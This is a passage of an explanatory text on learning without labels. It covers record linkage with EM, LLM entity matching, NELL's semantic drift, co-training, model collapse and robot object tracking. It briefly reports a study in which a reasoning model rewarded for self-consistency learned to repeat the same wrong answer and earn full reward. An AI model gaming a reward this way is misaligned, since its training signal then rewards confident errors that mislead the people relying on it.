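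The other number, *u*, is easier to estimate. In the example, 99.9% of the million pairs are non-matches, so the share of *all* pairs that agree on a field is very close to *u*. In *Estimating parameters for probabilistic linkage of privacy-preserved datasets*, Brown, Randall and colleagues (2017) estimated *u* from millions of Australian hospital records without knowing which pairs matched. They got about 0.083 (one in twelve) for month of birth and 0.50 for sex.

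But a low *u* doesn't show that a field marks identity, so the statistician still needs *m*. If two hospitals each give their records random serial numbers, a record from one will almost never have the same number as a record from the other, even when both belong to the same patient.

### Two ways to get *m*

| | Labelled pairs | Expectation-maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Pairs whose true status they know | A rough first guess at *m*, *u* and the share of matches |
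| Where *m* comes from | Counting agreements among the known matches | Guessing the matches, counting agreements among them, and repeating |
| What it relies on | A sample that resembles the rest of the files | Fields that are independent within each group |
| Main danger | Wrong or untypical labels | Groups that are not matches and non-matches |

Benjamin Tepping proposed the first method, which is to draw a sample of pairs, find out which ones match, and count. Fellegi and Sunter saw it mainly as a check on other estimates, because it might be difficult to identify the matches accurately and cheaply. A random sample is also wasteful. In the example, 10,000 random pairs would contain only about ten matches.

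Official identity numbers can supply the labels instead. *Linkage of HIV treatment and population-based surveillance records in rural South Africa* describes a labelled set that researchers built from records with national identity numbers. They discarded numbers that failed a checksum or contradicted the recorded date of birth. The government issues these numbers only to citizens and permanent residents aged 16 or over, so the labels leave out children and many migrants, whose records may contain different kinds of error.

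Official ID numbers can also be wrong. In *Accuracy of Probabilistic Linkage Using the Enhanced Matching System*, researchers linked English health records without using patients' NHS numbers, then used those numbers to check the result. The method, which included manual review, found 1,066 of 1,071 true matches. It also linked two pairs of records whose NHS numbers differed, but both pairs agreed on name, date of birth, sex and address, so the mistake was probably in the NHS number.

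Fellegi and Sunter also showed how to estimate *m* and *u* without labeled pairs. With three fields, there are seven unknowns: three values of *m*, three of *u*, and the share of pairs that match. Each field either agrees or disagrees, which gives eight patterns of agreement. Once the total number of pairs is fixed, seven of the eight pattern counts are free to vary, so they give seven equations for the seven unknowns. Two fields would give only three equations for five unknowns.

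For larger numbers of fields, Winkler in 1988 and Matthew Jaro in 1989 proposed expectation-maximisation (EM), according to *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020). EM alternates between guessing which pairs match and re-estimating *m* and *u* from those guesses.

### One round by hand

Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and three fields. The first four columns of the table are all that the statistician can observe.

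| Surname | Birth year | Sex | Pairs | Chance of a match | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | agrees | 774 | 96.4% | 746.3 |
| agrees | agrees | differs | 126 | 42.8% | 53.9 |
| agrees | differs | agrees | 486 | 42.8% | 208.1 |
| differs | agrees | agrees | 486 | 42.8% | 208.1 |
| agrees | differs | differs | 414 | 2.0% | 8.4 |
| differs | agrees | differs | 414 | 2.0% | 8.4 |
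| differs | differs | agrees | 3,654 | 2.0% | 74.4 |
| differs | differs | differs | 3,646 | 0.06% | 2.1 |

The last two columns come from the first round:

1. **First guess.** Brown and colleagues started with *m* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.1 for every field, which treats all fields as equally useful. Suppose also that 5% of the pairs match.
2. **Guess the matches.** For a pair that agrees on everything, multiply the share of matches by the chance of that pattern among matches: 0.05 × 0.8³ = 0.0256. Do the same for non-matches: 0.95 × 0.1³ = 0.00095. The chance of a match is 0.0256 ÷ (0.0256 + 0.00095), or 96.4%. The 774 pairs with this pattern therefore count as 746.3 matches. Repeat this for each row.
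3. **Re-estimate.** The expected matches add up to about 1,310, so the new share is 13.1%. Those that agree on surname add up to 1,016.7, so the new *m* for surname is 1,016.7 ÷ 1,310, or 0.78. In total, 1,800 pairs agree on surname, which leaves 783.3 of them among the 8,690 expected non-matches. The new *u* is 0.09.

The next round starts from these estimates. The counts in the table came from 1,000 matches and 9,000 non-matches with known values, so we can check the progress. Birth year has the same values as surname in this example.

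| | First guess | After one round | After three rounds | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m*, surname | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| *u*, surname | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| *m*, sex | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| *u*, sex | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Share of matches | 5% | 13.1% | 12.6% | 10% |

Agreement on sex and agreement on surname were each worth 3.0 points at the start. After one round, agreement on sex is worth 1.0 and agreement on surname 3.1. EM has identified which field matters less without using any labelled pairs. Later rounds approach the true values slowly, and a round that starts from the true values leaves them unchanged.

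This works because some fields agree together more often than they would by chance. Surname agrees in 18% of the pairs, and so does birth year. If the two were unrelated, both would agree in about 324 pairs, but both agree in 900. Under the model, this excess can only arise if the pairs are a mixture of two groups. The learner with the striped and plain sightings relied on the same kind of agreement between features.

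The result also depends on the first guess. If *m* and *u* start out equal for every field, all pairs get the same chance of being a match, and more rounds won't separate them. If *m* starts below *u*, EM may find the right two groups but label the matches as non-matches. The statistician has to supply the assumption that records of the same person tend to agree.

### When EM finds the wrong groups

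EM works poorly when there are too few matches, as Brown and colleagues note. In the example, about 90 of the 9,000 non-matches agree on both surname and birth year by chance, and this number would typically vary by about 9 between sets of files. The 1,000 matches add 810 such pairs, far more than that variation. Ten matches would add about eight, which nobody could distinguish from it.

*Investigating increased admissions to neonatal intensive care in England* reports that EM failed on real data. The researchers linked English hospital records with EPICure, a study of very premature babies. For 1995, EM found 36% of the true matches, and only 0.5% of its links were correct. Using weights set by their best guess, the researchers found 60% of the true matches, and 19% of the links were correct. EM's failure may be partly because there were fewer than 700 true matches.

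Fields that depend on each other cause a different problem, because the score counts the same evidence twice. With Brown and colleagues' estimates for New South Wales, agreement on suburb adds 9.2 points and agreement on postcode adds 8.1. But two people in the same suburb will usually have the same postcode, so the second agreement should add far fewer points. Fellegi and Sunter expected linkage to work despite such dependence if the files contained enough identifying information. The Australian linkage was very accurate despite this overlap, which supports their view.

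Dependence does more harm when it comes from a different grouping of the records, such as households. A family of four that appears in both files produces 16 pairs: four matches and 12 pairs of relatives. The relatives agree on surname, address and telephone number. If most of the fields are shared within families like this, the two groups that best explain the agreements are "same household" and "different household". EM then learns values that are accurate for identifying households rather than people.

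Winkler warns in *Machine Learning and Record Linkage* (2011) that EM is a general method of clustering, so there is "no assurance" that its two groups will be the matches and the non-matches. He recommends applying EM to a subset of pairs that contains most of the matches, with fields that clearly separate matches from non-matches and starting values from similar files. The model can also have a third group for pairs of relatives, but a person has to know about households to see why it is necessary.

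### What people still choose

EM estimates how much weight each field should get, but people choose the fields and decide what counts as agreement. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage* gives the example of treating two birth years as agreeing if they are at most one year apart, and notes that this decision is not directly part of Fellegi and Sunter's theory.

The decision can determine the result. Winkler's overview includes the records "Javier Martinez, 49 E Applecross Road", aged 33, and "Haveir Marteenez, 49 Aplecross Raod", aged 36. If agreement means identical text, this pair disagrees on every field and gets the lowest possible score. To link the records, a statistician has to supply a measure of spelling similarity and a way to divide addresses into parts. Winkler reports that this kind of cleaning and standardising, which people design by hand, improves matching much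 more than better estimates of *m* and *u*, the parameters that EM learns.

People also choose which pairs to compare. Two files of 100,000 records each produce ten billion pairs, so programs usually compare only records that already agree on something, such as date of birth. Statisticians call this blocking. If two records of one person fall into different blocks, no later step can link them.

### Accuracy with and without labelled pairs

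Brown and colleagues made the comparison most directly. They used hospital records that already had reliable links, hid those links from EM, and calculated the true *m* and *u* from them. They then linked the records with each set of values and computed F1, which combines precision (the share of links that are correct) and recall (the share of true matches found) into a score with a maximum of 1.

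| Records from | F1 with values from the known matches | F1 with *m* from EM |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| South Australia | 0.953 | 0.958 |
| Western Australia | 0.991 | 0.992 |

These are averages over five samples, at the best threshold for each. Choosing the threshold without labels lowered the score by at most about half a percentage point. The researchers were surprised that EM did slightly better than the true values and could not fully explain it. On artificial records where 20% of the values were missing and another 20% corrupted, EM scored 0.50 and the true values 0.52. So the lack of labels lowered scores very little, at least in files with many matches.

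The 1990 US census shows why a statistician might prefer EM even when some labels are available. The Census Bureau matched the census with a second survey of the same areas to find out whom it had missed. Winkler and Thibaudeau, in *An Application of the Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, explain that the program computed all the crucial values from the files being matched. The best values differed even between neighbouring areas, so using labels would have required a separate sample for each of the 457 regions into which the Bureau divided the country.

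Field checks found that 0.2% of the links were false. About 200 clerks finished the work in three to six weeks, whereas the Bureau had expected manual matching to take 3,000 people several months and produce up to 5% false links. At one point, the number of pairs that needed a clerk rose sharply in three regions. Two typists had bypassed the checks on year of birth, which made age useless for comparing their records, and EM had adjusted to the fault before anyone knew about it.

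Without labels, though, a statistician usually can't tell how accurate a linkage is. Winkler concludes in *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* that estimating the rates of both false matches and missed matches is probably impossible in general without labelled pairs. Locatello and colleagues found much the same when they tried to pick good models without labels.

One partial remedy is self-training. Winkler treated the highest-scoring pairs as matches and the lowest-scoring as non-matches, much as a program can grow a category from a few examples by adding its most confident guesses. In one pair of files, 0.8% of the assumed matches and 0.1% of the assumed non-matches were wrong. But the method gives almost no help with the hardest pairs, which score in between and get no label. In these files there were 9,231 such pairs, including about one in eight of all the true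 matches.

### Matching by language models

A language model can compare two records without labelled pairs or values of *m* and *u*, because it has learned from its training text that "St" can mean "Street" and that someone called Bob is often named Robert. This makes premise 4 false, because the model's starting core includes knowledge about which differences matter.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested record matching on lists of people and companies under sanctions, using pairs labelled by human analysts. The matcher already in use, which weighs 18 hand-chosen comparisons, had an F1 of 91.3%. GPT-4o reached 99.0% without seeing any labelled examples, and a much smaller model that can run locally reached 98.2%.

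Two men on a Pakistani list share a name and a country but have different identity numbers and fathers. The older matcher scored the pair 0.98 out of 1, although a reader would notice the contradiction.

The gap is real but smaller than it looks. The operators of the older matcher set its threshold low on purpose, so that it would miss almost nothing and analysts could reject the false links. Calling every pair a match would score 87%, because 77% of the pairs match. About a third of the pairs followed automatically from other matches, which raised every system's score. Most of the lists are also public, so the models' training data may have included some of them.

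People still had to define what counts as disagreement, but they now did so in the prompt. The standard prompt was to look for contradictions and ignore missing information. Models that followed it sometimes rejected true matches because a date or identity number was off by one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 95.5% because it missed 8% of the matches. The models also had trouble with names in different alphabets.

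Results on shopping sites are less impressive. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) compared a language model with a rule that measures how many words two product listings have in common, using 2,194 pairs from the shops Abt and Buy. The rule had an F1 of 0.950 and the model 0.948. Adding examples and advice about product codes to the prompt lowered the model's score to 0.914. Each method was right on more than 60 pairs that the other got wrong.

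In *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025), a model without labelled examples scored only 0.849 on data from the same two shops. Some of the difference probably comes from which pairs were compared, because telling a camera from a toaster is easier than telling two versions of one camera apart. Across six collections, scores ranged from 0.581, for products from Amazon and Google, to 0.949, for academic papers. Asking the model to reason in several steps raised the lowest score to 0.652 but lowered some of the others.

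A model that judges one pair at a time also can't learn what EM learned about the two typists. Only the file as a whole shows that year of birth isn't good evidence in these records, though general knowledge suggests it would be.

Training on labelled pairs can adapt a language model to particular files. In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on nine collections of labelled pairs, in 1,215 runs. Models that read both records together did better than models that turned each record into a list of numbers and then compared the lists. Models that wrote out their answer as text were not generally better than models that produced a score, but they did better when the test data differed from the training data.

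When the features of matches and non-matches changed between training and test, larger models sometimes made more false matches because they relied more on shortcuts, which are features that had happened to separate the training pairs. Zhang and colleagues concluded that representative training pairs can matter as much as model size, or more.

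## How NELL grew categories from a few labelled examples

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program at Carnegie Mellon University, began reading the web in January 2010 and ran day and night for years. People gave it about a dozen examples of each category, such as cities or birds, and left it to find the rest. NELL therefore had to produce nearly all of its labels itself, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained their models on labelled pairs that people had already collected.

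### What NELL started with

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe the first version. Its starting core contained:

- 123 categories and 55 relations between their members, such as which team plays which sport
- 10 to 15 examples of each category and relation, with five ready-made text patterns per category and five false examples per relation
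- rules stating which categories contain or exclude each other (every athlete is a person, and no athlete is a sport), and which categories a relation can connect
- 500 million web pages, which yielded two billion sentences

NELL therefore had to learn which noun phrases name a city and which features of a phrase show this, but not that cities are a kind of thing. The labelled examples gave it some groups to start from, so premise 4 of the circularity argument is false.

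NELL worked in rounds, each of which took about a day at first:

1. **Learn features from the current members.** One component looked for wording that tends to surround them, such as "mayor of X". Another looked for web pages that list several of them together. A third looked at the phrases themselves, and learned for example that a name ending in "peak" is probably a mountain.
2. **Propose new members.** Each component applied its features to phrases that were not yet in the category.
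3. **Accept some of them.** A separate component accepted a proposal if one source gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several sources proposed it. It rejected anything that already belonged to an excluded category.
4. **Repeat.** The components retrained on the longer list.

The wording component calculated its probabilities with a rough formula, 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where *c* is the number of patterns that had picked out the phrase. Three patterns give 0.875 and four give 0.94, so four patterns were enough to add a member without support from any other component.

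Carlson and colleagues saw this loop as an approximation to expectation-maximization (EM). EM would give every possible fact a probability in each round, but NELL considered tens of millions of noun phrases, far too many for this, so it stored only its most confident guesses. The first version never withdrew a guess it had accepted.

### Two rounds of learning "city"

Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Never Ending Learning*, a set of lecture slides, show what can happen when a program learns a category from wording alone:

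| Round | Patterns learned | Members added |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle, Cupertino |
| 1 | "mayor of X", "live in X" | San Francisco, Austin, denial |
| 2 | "X is home of", "traits such as X" | Berlin, anxiety, selfishness |

The phrase "live in X" matches "live in Seattle", but it also matches "live in denial". Once the program counts "denial" as a city, it looks for wording that surrounds "denial" and finds "traits such as X", which brings in more traits. Researchers use the term semantic drift for this process, in which a few wrong members lead to wrong phrases, which then bring in more wrong members.

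NELL had two defences against mistakes such as classing "denial" as a city. If it had already classed "denial" as an emotion, and nothing could be both an emotion and a city, it could not accept the word as a city. It also used other sources of evidence, such as lists on web pages, and a page that lists Paris, Seattle and Austin is unlikely to list denial too.

In a test over ten rounds, Mitchell and colleagues measured how many of the extracted members were correct with and without these defences:

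| | Wording alone | Page layout alone | Both, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 41% | 59% | 90% |
| Relations | 69% | 91% | 95% |

The last column combines both defences, so the figures don't show how much each one contributed.

### How accurate NELL was

In its first 67 days, NELL added 242,453 claims, which its designers call beliefs whether or not they are true. To estimate NELL's precision, judges checked 100 beliefs from each third of the run and found that 90% were correct in the first third, 71% in the second and 57% in the last. With samples this size, each figure could easily be off by several points, but not by enough to explain the decline.

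Some of the decline was unavoidable, because the easiest facts come first, but its size varied widely between categories. In samples of 25, every belief about record labels was correct throughout. For card games, precision fell from 40% to 20% to zero, while the number of members NELL added rose from 584 in the first third of the run to 2,472 in the last. Spam from gambling sites had filled the category with phrases like "deposit casino bonuses free online list".

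People did almost nothing to correct NELL during those 67 days. They spent a few minutes at a time approving or rejecting the inference rules it proposed, such as "if an athlete plays for a team and the team is in a league, then the athlete is in that league".

After about a hundred rounds, people began spending five minutes on each category and relation every ten rounds, according to the 2010 slides. Of the 182 they checked at round 100, 137 needed little or no correction and 45 needed a lot. The quickest repair was to delete everything NELL had added after a certain round and label a few of the mistakes as counterexamples. By 2011, NELL had more than half a million beliefs, and about 85% of them were correct.

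*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that people marked 85,088 beliefs as wrong over the first 802 rounds. That averages only 2.4 a month for each category or relation, but the total is far more than the number of labels NELL started with. By July 2017, NELL had about 117 million beliefs, only 3.8 million of them held with high confidence.

The researchers also tested whether NELL had become better at reading. They took its knowledge base at twelve points between 2010 and 2016, retrained the program on each one, and used it to make new predictions for 31 categories and relations. They checked about 11,000 predictions by hand and found that the later versions ranked correct predictions higher. This is good evidence that NELL improved, but people's corrections to its knowledge base contributed to the improvement.

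### The cookies error

NELL's best-known mistake began with a correct belief, that cookies are baked goods. The wording component learned the pattern "X are enabled in" from text around "cookies", but that text came from instructions for web browsers. The pattern matched "persistent cookies", which are files that websites store on a computer. The component that examines the phrases themselves had learned that the names of baked goods often end in "cookies", so it also classified "persistent cookies" as a baked good, and NELL accepted the classification.

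Carnegie Mellon University's project page, *NELL*, reports that filing "internet cookies" under baked goods set off a "domino effect" of mistakes in that category. Neither defence caught the first mistake. NELL apparently had no category for computer files where it could have put the phrase instead. Its two components were supposed to make unrelated errors, but the same ambiguous word caused both to make this one.

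Mutual exclusion can catch a wrong member of a category only if NELL also has another category where that member belongs. Mitchell and colleagues report that NELL was right about more than 95% of its most confident predictions for rivers and body parts, but fewer than half of those for "machine learning author". Many of its errors in that category were computer scientists from other fields. A category for authors in human-computer interaction would probably have caught some of them, but a person would have had to think to add it.

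The emotion category also drifted. NELL first found words like "shame", "guilt" and "regret". By round 100 it had 2,636 "emotions", and the newest included "policy relevance" and "practical assistance". One of the newest patterns was "browser with JavaScript X". For years, NELL also filed phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", under positions in sports teams. A few such phrases do name positions, and NELL could not easily separate them from the rest.

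### When two views provably work

NELL's use of several sources goes back to Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*. Their example was sorting web pages, where one view of a page is the words on it and the other is the words in links that point to it. In co-training, a classifier for each view labels examples for the other. They proved that unlabelled examples are enough to reach any desired accuracy if four conditions hold:

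- Each view would be enough to classify the examples, given plenty of labels.
- The views are independent once the true category is known. Among pages that are course home pages, for instance, the words on a page must give no clue to the words in its links.
- The learning method can cope with labels that are wrong at random.
- One view starts with a classifier that is somewhat better than guessing.

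The second condition matters most, because it makes one classifier's mistakes look like random noise to the other. Suppose that half of all phrases name baked goods, and that a poor spelling rule accepts half of the phrases. Of those it accepts, 70% are baked goods, and of those it rejects, 30% are. Now consider three wordings:

| Wording | Where it occurs | Share of accepted phrases | Share of rejected phrases |
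|---|---|---|---|
| "freshly baked X" | 40% of baked goods, nothing else | 28% | 12% |
| "the price of X" | 10% of all phrases | 10% | 10% |
| "X are enabled in" | 40% of the phrases accepted by mistake, nothing else | 12% | 0% |

The first two wordings satisfy the independence condition. The spelling rule's mistakes shrink the gap for "freshly baked X" from 40 points to 16, but the gap still points the right way, and "the price of X" still shows none. In general, if a wording occurs with a share *p*₁ of the members and *p*₀ of everything else, the gap is

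(*a* − *b*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

where *a* and *b* are the shares of true members among the accepted and rejected phrases. Here *a* − *b* is 0.4. As long as the spelling rule is better than guessing, this factor is positive, so a learner with enough phrases can tell which wordings matter. It can then use them to correct the spelling rule.

The third wording breaks the condition because it occurs exactly where the spelling rule is wrong. It never occurs with a baked good, yet it shows a gap of 12 points in favour of baked goods. More data would only make the learner more confident in this mistake.

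In Blum and Mitchell's experiment, co-training from 12 labelled pages reduced the error rate from 11.1% to 5.0%. The two views of a real web page are not fully independent, so the method can help even when the proof doesn't strictly apply.

### Consistent but wrong

NELL could check whether its components agreed with each other, but not whether they were right. Mitchell and colleagues consider this a basic problem for any system that learns on its own, since wrong predictions can agree with wrong observations.

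Under some conditions, though, agreement does reveal accuracy. Two yes-or-no classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and they err at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, they agree at the rate

*a*₁₂ = (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₁*e*₂

Three classifiers form three pairs, whose agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown error rates. For example, if the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, the classifiers' error rates could be 10%, 20% and 30%, or 90%, 80% and 70%. To choose between these solutions, we have to assume that the classifiers do better than chance.

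NELL's classifiers did not make fully independent errors, so the researchers assumed only that weaker dependence between errors is more probable than stronger dependence. For 15 categories, their accuracy estimates differed from the true accuracies by less than one percentage point on average. Mitchell and colleagues had not yet built this check into NELL when they published their account in 2018.

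### One name for two things, two names for one

The cookies error arose partly because NELL's first version stored facts about phrases rather than the things they refer to. The entry "apple" covered both a fruit and a company, and the company also had a second entry, "apple computer".

*Which Noun Phrases Denote Which Concepts?* (Krishnamurthy and Mitchell, 2011) describes ConceptResolver, a component that separates names from the things they refer to. It handles ambiguous names by assuming that a name refers to at most one thing in each category. NELL had filed "apple" under both fruits and companies, so ConceptResolver created two senses of the word and attached each fact to the sense that fit. A fact about Apple's chief executive, for example, went to the company because, of the two, only a company can have a chief executive.

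The next step is to find different names for one thing, which ConceptResolver does separately for each category:

1. People label ten pairs of names that mean the same thing. The program makes 50 counterexamples by combining names from different pairs.
2. It trains two classifiers. One compares the spelling of the names, and the other compares what NELL has stored about them.
3. Each classifier labels new pairs, and the program adds the most confident labels from both to the training set. It does this 50 times, which is co-training again.
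4. It combines the two classifiers' scores and merges names into groups, starting with the most similar, until no merger looks more likely right than wrong. Grouping also ensures that if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C.

The second classifier learns, separately for each category, which features indicate that two names refer to the same thing. For example, two city names with the same mayor probably refer to one city, but two city names in the same country probably don't. The program doesn't have to be told this, but it does need the ten labelled pairs, NELL's list of relations, and a note of which relations can have only one value.

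Krishnamurthy and Mitchell tested ConceptResolver on seven categories. On average, 87% of the senses it created corresponded to something real, and 85% of the names in its groups belonged there. The 85% is a share of individual names and excludes groups with only one name. Counting pairs of names is stricter. For example, if one name in a group of five is wrong, 80% of the names belong but only six of the ten pairs are correct.

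| Category | Names that belong in their group | Pairs that are correct | True pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches | 90% | 83% | 88% |
| Companies | 93% | 79% | 44% |
| Countries | 98% | 94% | 15% |
| Sports teams | 95% | 87% | 15% |
| Stadiums and venues | 84% | 65% | 49% |
| Athletes | 69% | 41% | 45% |
| Cities | 66% | 30% | 10% |

Averaged over the seven categories, 68% of the pairs ConceptResolver matched were correct, and it found 38% of the true pairs, so it was much better at avoiding false mergers than at finding all the names of a thing. It did badly with athletes because none of NELL's relations picks out a single athlete. Thousands of people play baseball and dozens play for any one team, so a shared sport or team is weak evidence that two names refer to the same athlete, just as a matching sex is weak evidence that two hospital records belong to the same patient. It also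 grouped the pitcher Francisco Rodriguez with the San Francisco Giants.

Even a good category had errors of this kind. One group in a sample of company groups merges "l 3 communications", a defence company, with "level 3 communications", a separate telecommunications company.

The rule that a name can refer to only one thing per category also causes errors. In Freebase, a large hand-edited database, the average city name in the test matched almost four places. Most names matched only one, but a few matched many. ConceptResolver could represent only one of the places that shared a name, and would put facts about the others in the same entry. Krishnamurthy and Mitchell suggested splitting categories more finely, such as dividing sports teams by sport. That would separate two teams with the same name in different sports, but not two towns called Springfield.

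### Could NELL add categories of its own?

NELL was better at adding relations than categories. A component called OntExt took two existing categories, such as drugs and diseases, and collected sentences that mentioned a member of each. It grouped similar wordings, so that "may cause" and similar phrases could become the relation "drug has side effect". A trained classifier and then a person decided which relations to keep. By 2018, OntExt had added 62 relations, including which clothes go together and which foods animals eat. A later program, VerbKB, proposed 86,000 groups of verbs as relations, far more than NELL could handle, and the researchers were still looking for a way to choose among them.

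To find new categories, the researchers added a relation meaning "is a kind of" within a category and let NELL learn it like any other. *Never Ending Language Learning* (Mitchell, 2014) reports that NELL found pets (hamsters, ferrets, parrots) and predators (bears, wolves, eagles) under animals. Under chemicals it found fossil fuels, with coal and natural gas as members but also "monoxide" and "gases". Mitchell gives no accuracy figure, and the examples, which come from a slide, are probably among the better ones.

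All of these are subdivisions of categories that people had supplied, and NELL found them because writers on the web had already named them in phrases like "ferrets and other pets". In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues still listed inventing categories automatically as future work. NELL also couldn't change some parts of itself. For example, its method for finding noun phrases was fixed, so it couldn't learn to find them better.

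### Models trained on their own output

A language model trained on text from an earlier model has the same weakness as NELL, because the earlier model's mistakes become part of its training data. It can also lose correct information. Suppose one sentence in a hundred mentions ferrets, and each new model learns from 100 sentences written by the last one. Even if every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training sentences, there is a 37% chance that the first batch contains no ferrets. If so, no later model will mention them.

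Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called model collapse, in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). They repeatedly retrained a small language model on its own text, and it got worse with each generation. When they kept a tenth of the original human text in every training set, it got only slightly worse.

Whether models trained on earlier models' output collapse depends on what happens to the old data. *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues, compares three policies. Models collapsed when each generation's output replaced all earlier data. They remained stable when the output was added to the earlier data and the next model trained on all of it, even though the share of human data kept shrinking. When data accumulated but each model could train only on a sample of fixed size, performance declined slowly. NELL's first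 version also kept its original examples, but it still drifted because a handful of correct examples could not outweigh thousands of wrong ones.

Other models learn from their own judgment of which answers are right. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), by Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues, tested this on mathematics problems. The model answered each problem many times and was rewarded for giving its most common answer. At first this worked about as well as training with the true answers. But after enough training, the model became more consistent without becoming more correct, as NELL had. It learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the full reward, and its accuracy collapsed.

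An outside check by a person, a better model or, as in much of mathematics and programming, an automatic test can prevent this. But the check also limits what the model can learn. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), Bingji Yi and colleagues analysed a simple statistical model that retrains only on those of its outputs that a verifier accepts. The model improves at first and does not collapse, but it eventually settles on whatever the verifier favours. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and can reverse.

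## Following things through time: a robot, newborn chicks and infants

NELL needed labelled examples because a page of text doesn't show which phrases refer to the same thing. But when a robot watches someone push a chair across a room, it can see the chair pass through every point on the way. The robot can treat what it sees moving along that unbroken path as one thing before it knows anything about chairs.

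Paths supply many examples. Suppose a sensor scans a room twelve times a second while two people walk through it for ten seconds, well apart. Each path contains 120 appearances of one person, so the two paths give 14,280 matching pairs. Pairing appearances across the paths gives 14,400 non-matching pairs, because one person can't be in two places at once. A learner could use these pairs to estimate how often each feature agrees among matches and among non-matches, which are the *m* and *u* of record linkage.

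These examples are a biased sample, though. Scans a twelfth of a second apart are almost identical, so nearly every feature looks reliable over ten seconds. For example, a red coat identifies a person throughout a walk but may not help a week later.

### What a robot can learn before it has objects

Benjamin Kuipers and his students at the University of Texas at Austin built robots that learn in stages. Weak, general methods produce what stronger, more specific methods need. Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues call this bootstrap learning in *Bootstrap learning of foundational representations* (2006).

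*Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors* (Pierce and Kuipers, 1997) covers the earliest stage. Its program received 29 numbers from a simulated robot and sent two back, with no information about what any of them meant. Twenty-four of the inputs came from a ring of distance sensors (one broken), one from the battery and four from a compass.

The program moved the robot at random for five minutes and grouped inputs that behaved alike. The 23 working distance sensors formed one group, and every other input stayed on its own. Sensors on opposite sides of the ring had little in common, but they were linked through the sensors between them, each of which behaved like its neighbours. The program then placed sensors with similar readings close together and recovered the ring, with a gap where the broken sensor belonged. It also identified which motor signals turn the robot and which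 drive it forward.

This stage assumes a static world, in which nothing changes unless the robot moves. The program could therefore learn the layout of the robot's body, but not about pedestrians, who move on their own.

### From laser readings to objects

Modayil and Kuipers (2004), in *Towards Bootstrap Learning for Object Discovery*, used a real robot in a building where people walked about. Its laser scanner measured the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, in a single horizontal plane, so a pedestrian appeared as two blobs where the plane cut through the legs. The robot found objects in six steps:

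1. It built a map on the assumption that nothing moves. The map divides the floor into cells and gives each a probability of being occupied. Modayil and Kuipers added a label to each cell: permanent if it had never been empty, and transient if it had.
2. It picked out the readings that violated the assumption. A reading in a permanent cell comes from a wall or from furniture that has always been there. A reading in a transient cell comes from something that has arrived since. A bin that is standing still counts as an object if the robot once saw its place empty.
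3. It clustered these readings. Any two less than 0.5 m apart went into the same cluster, and chains of such pairs joined up. A cluster at one moment is a snapshot of an object.
4. It followed each cluster from scan to scan. To compare two snapshots, it added the distance between their centres to the difference between their radii. A snapshot continued an earlier one if this sum was below 1 m and every rival scored more than 1 cm worse.
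5. It built up an outline of anything that stood still, by collecting snapshots as it moved around the thing. The outline was complete when it included at least one view from each of six directions. If the thing seemed to move, the robot discarded the outline.
6. It sorted the outlines into categories, using a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1. An outline within 0.33 of exactly one known type joined that type. If it was within 0.33 of several types, the robot left it undecided, and if it was near none, it became a new type.

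The robot learned four categories this way: a recycling bin, a chair, a robotic wheelchair and another mobile robot. It also followed pedestrians, but their outlines changed too much for it to build a shape for them.

Modayil and Kuipers called their results "purely qualitative". They presented maps and outlines but no success rates, because they thought it was not yet clear which quantities would measure what they were trying to achieve.

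The six steps and their thresholds were built in, as were the assumptions that most of the world stands still, that readings close together belong to one thing, and that a thing moves only a little between scans. The limit on movement was loose. At twelve scans a second, 1 m per scan allows speeds of about 12 metres a second, as fast as a top sprinter. The map-making method was also built in, and Kuipers and colleagues had only a sketch of how a robot might learn it. The robot learned which things were in the room, their outlines and how many types there were.

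### Where the path breaks

The robot could keep tracking an object that was missing from two scans in a row, but it ended the track after a third. It would therefore count a pedestrian hidden behind a pillar for a quarter of a second as two different people.

Things that come too close together cause a different failure. Modayil and Kuipers (2008), in *The initial development of object knowledge by a learning robot*, show an example in which two people walked towards each other and then apart. When they were close, the robot merged their readings into one cluster. The cluster matched both existing tracks equally well, so the robot ended both and started a third. When the people separated, the third track followed the person on the right and the robot started a fourth for the other, so it had counted four things where there were two people.

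Modayil and Kuipers proposed learning an object's features while it is easy to follow, then using those features to follow it when tracking is harder. A robot that knew a bin's outline could recognise the bin on the far side of a pillar. The 2004 system didn't yet use outlines to rejoin broken tracks, but later experiments tested whether the robot could recognise an object it had encountered before.

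### Ten objects, five times each

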